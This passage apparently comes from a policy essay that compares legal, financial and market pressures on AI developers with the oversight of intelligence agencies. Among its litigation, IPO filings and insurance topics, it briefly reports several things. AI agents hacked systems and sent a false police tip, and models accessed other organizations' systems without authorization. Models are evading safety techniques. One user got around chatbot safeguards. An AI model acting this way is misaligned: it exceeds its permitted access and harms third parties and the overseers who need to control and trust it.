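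British courts can hear secret evidence in civil cases under the Justice and Security Act 2013. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the evidence and argues for the claimant, but generally cannot discuss it with them. The claimant learns much less than they would through discovery, but a judge can rule on the facts in some cases that an American court would dismiss.

### What a plaintiff can claim against an AI company

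An AI company has no sovereign immunity and cannot claim the state secrets privilege for itself. Its first defense is that the law does not cover the harm. Plaintiffs can bring four main kinds of claim, and the kind they choose affects which internal documents they can demand.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Internal evidence that becomes relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defective design or missing warning caused the injury | Design choices, safety tests, rejected alternatives |
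| Negligence | The company owed the plaintiff a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury | What the company knew about the danger, and when |
| Consumer protection | The company misled or unfairly treated its customers | Internal findings that contradict public claims |
| Contract | The company broke a promise to the plaintiff | Usually little beyond the agreement and the breach |

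Contract is the weakest of the four for most users, because the company writes the agreement. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 limited its liability to $100 or the customer's payments over the previous year, whichever was greater.

The other claims tend to depend mainly on what the company knew. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while similar cases went ahead in state court. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, he refused partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and those might differ between users who harm themselves and users who harm others. Such a plaintiff therefore has good grounds to ask for internal risk assessments. If a target of surveillance asked the NSA for the equivalent, the government would invoke the state secrets privilege.

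State attorneys general mostly rely on consumer protection law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines suits that eight states announced on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If the cases proceed, the states can ask for the test results that OpenAI had when it made its public claims.

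### The chatbot death cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life that February. She alleged that the app's design had made him emotionally dependent on its characters. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says.

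In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app was a product where the claims concerned its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The distinction matters because product liability law has traditionally covered objects such as cars and ladders, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to the contents of a book.

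Conway assumed the allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and did not find that the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope".

Nobody found out whether he was right about this one. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle. According to the newspaper Dawn, the companies also settled suits in Colorado, New York and Texas and did not disclose the terms. Garcia's case produced the most important early ruling on chatbots as products, but no jury weighed the companies' internal records.

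Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet ChatGPT kept talking to him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It replied in court that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT. The suit is ongoing, and no court has decided between these accounts.

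San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with 11 others on 3 February, over the Raines' objection. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' original motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In that motion, the plaintiffs predicted "wide ranging discovery of terabytes of electronically stored data", which one family could hardly sort through alone. But coordination has slowed the Raines, who sued before the others. The order stayed every case until a coordinating judge took over, and in the meantime nobody could ask a judge to force OpenAI to hand over documents. Six months later, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the new judge, Ethan Schulman,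 had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. Four more suits followed in October, and their lawyers expect them to join the group.

Discovery also exposes the plaintiffs. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service, along with any videos and eulogies. OpenAI may need such evidence to argue that something else caused his death, but such requests will make other families more hesitant to sue.

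Causation is probably the hardest part of these cases. The logs record what ChatGPT wrote, but not what the user would have done without it. When the user harms someone else, the company can also argue that it could not have foreseen the crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made this argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and also said it had no duty to warn anyone. Causation is easier for plaintiffs in surveillance cases, because an unlawful interception is itself the wrong.

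A revised Product Liability Directive will soon make causation easier to prove in the European Union. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must also presume that defect or link, unless the company rebuts the presumption.

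### What Musk v. OpenAI brought out

The fullest disclosure so far came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a dispute about money and control. Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and later started a rival company, sued in 2024, claiming that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose by building a for-profit business. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, sent the case to a jury in January.

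The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence that month, according to the newsletter Sources. The evidence included parts of the depositions (interviews under oath) of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive and two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley had voted to remove Altman in November 2023.

Outsiders knew little about why OpenAI's board removed Altman. The board said only that he had not been "consistently candid", and in March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of a law firm's investigation. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* gives much more detail. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also said that most of the memo's screenshots came from another executive, Mira Murati,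 and that he had not checked some of its claims with the people involved. The memo is evidence of what one senior insider believed, but the court made no finding that he was right.

Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's private diary. In late 2017, Brockman had written that if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months after professing commitment to the nonprofit, "it was a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk had left out context, including his own earlier support for a for-profit company. The court had published the documents, so readers could compare the two versions.

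The trial lasted three weeks and made more emails and texts public. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports that it ended on 18 May, when the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. The jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

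The public therefore learned more about a frontier developer's leadership from a case that failed because it was filed too late than it had from any regulator. But few plaintiffs could force similar disclosures. Musk was one of the richest people in the world, had been present at the events, and had a business reason to embarrass OpenAI. The documents also dealt with the issues in his complaint, so they contain more about who controlled the company than about how it tested its models.

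### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits brought a more ambitious case in San Francisco Superior Court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

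They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under the word "unlawful", a plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them;
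- releasing advanced models despite the risk of a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control.

The hacking claim looks the strongest, since California already prohibits unauthorized access to computers, although its criminal statute requires the offender to act knowingly. No California statute prohibits developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits will probably have to rely on more general law for that claim. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of a whole community. That theory had a setback in November, when a California appeals court refused to revive school districts' negligence and nuisance claims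 against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

The Unfair Competition Law has its own test of who may sue. Until 2004, anyone could bring a case on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice. The *Aetna* ruling, which LASST relies on in its Hugging Face suit, lets an organization count staff time spent countering the practice, but not preparing the lawsuit. The four nonprofits will need to show that their staff spent time this way, and they can expect a close dispute over which of that work they would have done anyway.

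A private plaintiff who meets this test can ask for an injunction or the return of money, but not for damages. The nonprofits want an injunction imposing a freeze, which would be extraordinary. California judges sometimes decline to use this law to decide complex questions of economic policy that they think belong to the legislature. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing agents with access to the open internet, seems more plausible.

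Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* draws its opening allegations from public material. It cites news reports that AI agents tried to hack a university library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said he sees roughly a 25 per cent chance of AI going "really, really badly". These quotations show that executives have acknowledged a danger, but they don't show that any particular practice is illegal. If the case survives the companies' first attempt to dismiss it, the nonprofits could ask for the internal risk estimates behind such remarks. Those estimates might interest a legislature even if the judge denied the injunction.

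By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny.

Public officials have an easier path. California's attorney general can sue under the same law without showing a loss, and officials can demand documents before they sue. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October over safety incidents. Florida's request for a court order against OpenAI's development of new models was still pending in mid-November. After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports. It is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced the pause.

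### What stays confidential

Companies have several ways to keep a dispute private, including arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. OpenAI's terms of use require most American customers to arbitrate disputes. Arbitrators usually allow less discovery than courts, and the public has no right to the record. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother testified that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration because of terms her son supposedly accepted at 15.

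But arbitration clauses don't keep every claim out of court. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration. These clauses also generally cannot bind state attorneys general or bystanders who never agreed to them. Most people killed in an AI disaster would be bystanders, so arbitration hides customers' complaints more effectively than it would hide a catastrophe.

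The parties to a lawsuit usually agree to a protective order, which lets each side mark documents as confidential. The other side's lawyers may read these documents but not publish them. The public sees them only if someone files them with the court and the judge declines to seal them, so a plaintiff's lawyers see many documents that the public never does. A lawyer who finds evidence of a continuing danger may have to ask the judge's permission before telling a regulator.

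A judge can order a company to hand over trade secrets under restrictions, after weighing the plaintiff's need for the information against the harm from disclosure. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal judge in January 2026 upheld an order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with the users' identities removed. *United States v. Reynolds* does not allow judges to weigh a plaintiff's need against the harm from disclosing state secrets. Model weights and unreleased safety tests are among a developer's most valuable secrets, but a judge could still let an opposing expert examine them.

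A confidential settlement is harder to get around because the plaintiff has agreed to it. Families have every right to accept money and avoid a trial about their child. But the company can then keep its documents secret for an amount based on one family's loss, even though those documents might have helped thousands of other users.

### Damages larger than a company could pay

Lawsuits can also make a company careful by threatening it with damages. The threat works only up to the amount that the company can pay. Take again the invented 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people. At $13 million a death, the damages would be $130 billion. Suppose that the company and its insurers could pay $50 billion before it went bankrupt. Its expected bill is

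1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million a year,

although the expected harm is $130 million a year. A company that cared only about its own costs would not spend $60 million a year to remove the risk, even though that would be money well spent for everyone else. If the disaster were large enough, there might be no courts left to hear the claims. The problem is not only theoretical. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's share-offering documents of November 2026, which warn that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

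Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should make companies pay for the uninsurable risk when a smaller accident reveals it. The smaller accident must come from the same kind of failure, so that preventing one would help to prevent the other. The court would then add punitive damages to the compensation. Suppose that such an accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and does $20 million of damage. To cover the missing $80 million a year, the punitive damages would have to be

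$80 million ÷ 1/100 = $8 billion.

The company could survive that bill, and the prospect of paying it would give the company a reason to prevent the disaster. Weil also wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He would require companies to carry liability insurance too.

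American law makes awards of that size difficult. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's method requires an award of 400 times the compensation in this example. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. And a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, relying on experts whose estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

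Someone must also sue over the smaller accident. The Hugging Face break-in is a very clear example of the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face has not sued. A developer facing $8 billion in punitive damages would pay a great deal to settle privately with such a victim, but a settlement between business partners is unlikely to reflect the risk to everyone else.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that liability should work alongside regulation, not replace it. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) would have the government insure developers against catastrophe and charge each a fee based on its risk. Developers would pay before any accident, even a small one, and without a plaintiff having to sue. Trout would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers' own,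 with a scoring system that rewards honest answers. The scheme needs much the same private risk estimates that a plaintiff would seek in discovery.

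## Investors, customers and competitors as sources of pressure

A lawsuit usually starts after something has gone wrong. Investors, insurers and customers can put pressure on a company earlier, because it needs their money. An intelligence agency gets nearly all its money from the legislature. Congress could therefore act as a very demanding investor in the CIA or the NSA, but it seldom has.

### The intelligence budget

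A 2007 law requires the US government to publish the total budget for national intelligence each year. The figure for 2024 was $76.5 billion, with another $29.8 billion for military intelligence. Most agency and programme budgets are secret. Members of Congress can read them but cannot debate them openly, so a member who thinks a programme is unlawful has trouble persuading colleagues, let alone voters.

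Outsiders cannot say exactly how often Congress has used money to discipline an agency, because a secret cut would leave no public trace. Few cases are public. In the winter of 1975–76 Congress stopped funding the CIA's covert war in Angola. Between 1982 and 1984 it restricted and then banned CIA support for the Nicaraguan rebels, but officials evaded the ban by using money from arms sales to Iran. In 2003 it ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme for searching records such as purchases and travel, although parts of the work reportedly continued in secret. In July 2013, seven weeks after Snowden's first disclosure, the House voted 217–205 against ending funding for the bulk collection of phone records.

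The three successful cuts ended policies that Congress disliked. It is hard to find a public case in which Congress cut an agency's budget as a penalty for misleading the committees. One reason, according to Zegart, is that the intelligence committees do most of the oversight but the appropriations committees control the money, so an agency that has annoyed its overseers can seek support from the appropriators. Another is that cutting the NSA's budget would also reduce the intelligence it provides. A dissatisfied customer of an AI company, by contrast, can buy from a rival.

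### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The statement must describe the main risks of the investment. Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced that trading would begin the next day.

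Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In its complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund cites this warning from the amended version of 10 November.

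Some other warnings concern matters that overseers struggle to see from outside. Anthropic says that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warns that misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, could undermine this work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mills adds that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the first amendment, the company added that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

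California's officials receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal deployment. Anthropic's investors got a more general account, but it was public. No intelligence agency publishes a list of the ways its own work could end in disaster.

Critics still found the filing evasive. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it has little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. These criticisms seem fair, but securities law exists to protect people who buy shares, and it does not require the SEC to check a company's claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)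 carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

The warnings did not deter investors. On 17 November Anthropic expected to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day it increased the offering to 980 million shares and set the price at $83.

### If the statement were misleading

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the shares sue if the registration statement contained a false statement about something important to investors, or left out a fact that they needed in order not to be misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Suppose that Anthropic had hidden a serious incident, and that the share price fell from $83 to $60 when the news came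 out. If the original buyers still held all the shares, they could claim

$23 × 980 million ≈ $22.5 billion,

less any part of the fall that had another cause. The SEC can bring its own case, and wilful falsehood is a crime.

A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this ground. Alphabet had referred investors to its earlier warnings about possible security failures when it already knew of a flaw that had exposed users' data. Such rulings probably help explain why Anthropic described its models' break-ins instead of warning only that break-ins might occur.

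Securities law therefore encourages companies to be open about anything likely to move the share price, but an unlikely catastrophe hardly moves it. Suppose that the invented disaster described earlier, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, would make the shares worthless. A shareholder's expected loss would be 0.1 per cent of the investment a year, and many shares move by more than that on an ordinary day. This calculation excludes the 10,000 deaths. Securities law also does not require a company to reduce a danger that it has accurately described.

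Anthropic's new shareholders also have little voting power. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty gives directors some legal protection if they give up revenue for safety, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

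Private companies escape most of these disclosure duties. OpenAI already had lawyers working on a share offering before Anthropic filed, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

### Insurance

An insurer has a reason to care about safety before an accident because it will have to pay afterwards. It can charge a careless company more, insist on inspections or refuse cover. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, uses fire insurance to show how insurers might improve safety. Homeowners who make their houses fire-resistant also protect their neighbours, but gain nothing from that added protection. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood would have fewer claims to pay, so it may fund precautions that no single owner would. An insurer covering several AI developers might have a similar reason to pay for better safety tests.

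Insurers are not yet well placed to put pressure on AI developers. EconoFact compares AI with cyber insurance, where insurers lacked reliable data on past losses and often needed intrusive access to a client's systems to assess the risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers had no good way to verify a client's security, so they priced the risk without doing much to reduce it.

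A policy's coverage limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent harm, much as bankruptcy limits the threat of damages. In the invented example, an insurer that covers the developer for up to $1 billion has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million a year on preventing the disaster.

In practice, AI developers' insurance does seem to fall short. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers would not fully cover AI risks. Sellers (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

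Nuclear power suggests a partial remedy. If an accident at an American reactor costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, all the country's reactor operators must contribute, so each has a financial stake in the others' safety. Since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they have also inspected one another through a joint institute. Intelligence agencies have no such arrangement, because taxpayers cover their losses.

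### Large customers

Rijo reports that Anthropic has about 250 customers that each bring in more than $10 million a year. Customers that large can negotiate their terms. Sellers says the filing discloses "uncapped indemnities", which are promises to cover certain losses without limit. OpenAI's consumer terms, by contrast, limited many users to $100 in damages. Large buyers can also ask for security audits, prompt notice of incidents and control over how long the company keeps their data.

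Such terms mainly protect the buyer, and outsiders rarely see them. A bank wants to know that its records are safe, but has less reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. Customers' wishes can even conflict with safety. A company that keeps fewer records of how people use its models may please its customers, but will find it harder to spot misuse. Mowshowitz mentions data retention among Anthropic's difficulties in the third quarter.

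The US government used its power as a customer to try to remove a safeguard. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department later designated the company a "supply-chain risk". According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

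### Rivals

Competitors have the technical skill that many overseers lack. They can pay for access to a rival's released model, test it and publish the results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's released models. Anthropic reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI reported that Claude often declined to answer factual questions.

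Rivals' staff can also complain. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI, which published a report the next month, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

Competitors have reasons to exaggerate, and a developer can cut off their access to its models. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said that safety testing could continue. Competitors also cannot test a model that the developer uses only internally. Some of their complaints have little to do with safety. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* describes a suit by Musk's companies over Apple's exclusive deal to build ChatGPT into its products.

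Intelligence agencies have rivals too. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed other agencies' view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It was right, but the government did not release the text of the bureau's dissent until July 2003, four months after the invasion.

### The rewards of speed and silence

Anthropic told investors that it might delay or withhold a model that needed more testing, and that doing so could harm its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Its spending plans leave little room for a long delay. By November it had commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal

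$895.4 billion ÷ ($17.0 billion × 4) ≈ 13 years

of revenue. They stretch over about two decades and revenue is growing quickly, so Anthropic is not necessarily in trouble. But Mills notes that some agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and a company with such bills cannot stop selling for long. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves, and will not slow down alone.

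Competition can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. A company that reports one may look worse than a company that never searched its logs. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public anger and regulation on the whole industry. Each company therefore has reason to want its rivals to be careful, but also to hope that any accidents they have stay out of the news.

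### Lobbying, elections and suits against governments

Companies can try to change the rules that bind them. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

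Companies can also sue over laws that regulate them. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, which it said violated its right to free speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before the court had ruled. Many other companies had lobbied against the original law, so it is unclear how much the suit contributed.

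Anthropic's suit over the supply-chain designation is different because Anthropic was defending limits on the use of its models, and companies sometimes need a court to protect them from a government that abuses its power. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reports.

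An intelligence agency can do almost none of this openly. Federal law bars it from spending public money on campaigns to lobby Congress, its staff may not take an active part in partisan campaigns, and it cannot sue its overseers. But it can use secrecy. In March 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, publicly told the Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senators who knew this was false did not correct him because the programme was classified. In 2014, during the dispute over the CIA's entry into the committee's computer network, the CIA's acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the committee's staff, but the department declined.

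The agencies' private contractors can lobby and donate like any other company, which narrows the difference between the agencies and AI developers. The developers' resistance to oversight is easier to see, since many lobbying reports and lawsuits are public. It may also be more effective, because no agency can spend $100 million on elections.

### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI developers to slow down together so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI division and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded publicly the same day. On 18 September four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*.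 The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who lose money because of such an agreement can claim three times their loss. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the subscribers' argument that rivals give customers less for their money when they agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them.

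Proving an agreement will be difficult, because executives who praise the same essay have not obviously agreed to anything and the law allows each company to slow down on its own. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. But if they can prove both, the companies may not be able to defend the agreement by arguing that it made AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

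The subscribers may find it easier to establish standing to sue than people who fear an AI disaster, because a subscriber whose chatbot improves too slowly can allege a familiar financial injury.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. The companies later sought a broad exemption from Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration objected that the exemption would protect established companies from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it.

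The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than one would think from the debate. Companies can generally ask Congress together for regulation, and the subscribers do not object to that. Agreeing to delay new models is legally much riskier.

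Intelligence agencies face no such obstacle, because the Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government. In 2004 Congress created the post of director of national intelligence partly to make the agencies work together more closely.

Antitrust law both hinders and helps AI oversight. It discourages developers from agreeing to slow down, even if each would gladly do so if the others did. But it also discourages them from agreeing to stop testing and criticizing one another's models. Amodei's proposal would not require officials to attend the companies' conversations. An antitrust waiver that required this, and made the companies keep records, would be easier to defend.

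## What employees can tell journalists

Investors, customers and rivals mostly react to what a company releases or admits. Its employees know much more, and a journalist, unlike a plaintiff, can publish what they say without proving an injury or waiting for discovery. An NSA analyst who talks to a reporter risks prison, while an OpenAI researcher risks losing their job and perhaps shares worth a fortune. Even so, AI staff have told the public less than one would expect, given that they can speak without committing a crime.

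### Intelligence staff and the Espionage Act

US officials classify information by how much damage its disclosure could do. The highest level, "top secret", is for information that could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security if disclosed. Staff must sign a promise to protect classified information before they may see any.

The Espionage Act of 1917 is the main criminal law against leaking. It predates the modern classification system, so it refers to "information relating to the national defense". Anyone who wilfully gives such information to someone not entitled to it, with reason to believe it could hurt the United States or help a foreign country, faces up to ten years in prison on each count. In 1950 Congress added a section covering classified communications intelligence, the NSA's main business. Reporters are not entitled to the information under either section, and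 courts have not let defendants argue that the public needed to know.

A failed prosecution can still ruin a source. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, reported his concerns about a wasteful surveillance project to the Pentagon's inspector general and to congressional investigators, and later talked to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act with keeping classified documents, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. Prosecutors dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to misusing a government computer and got probation. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

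Intelligence staff also promise to let their agency review what they write about its work, even after they leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, broke that promise in 1977 when he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's chaotic departure from Saigon. The government conceded, for the purposes of its lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him hand over everything he had earned from it. The Court ruled 6–3, without hearing oral argument, that Snepp had betrayed a position of trust by denying the CIA a chance to check the manuscript. Justice Stevens wrote in dissent that the Court was enforcing "a species of prior restraint" on criticism of the government.

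### What the public learned from Snowden

The press had reported the NSA's collection of phone records long before Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists documents about it. *USA Today* described the program in May 2006, citing unnamed sources. Two of the three telephone companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper admitted a few weeks later that it could not confirm their involvement. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers, but he was not free to explain why.

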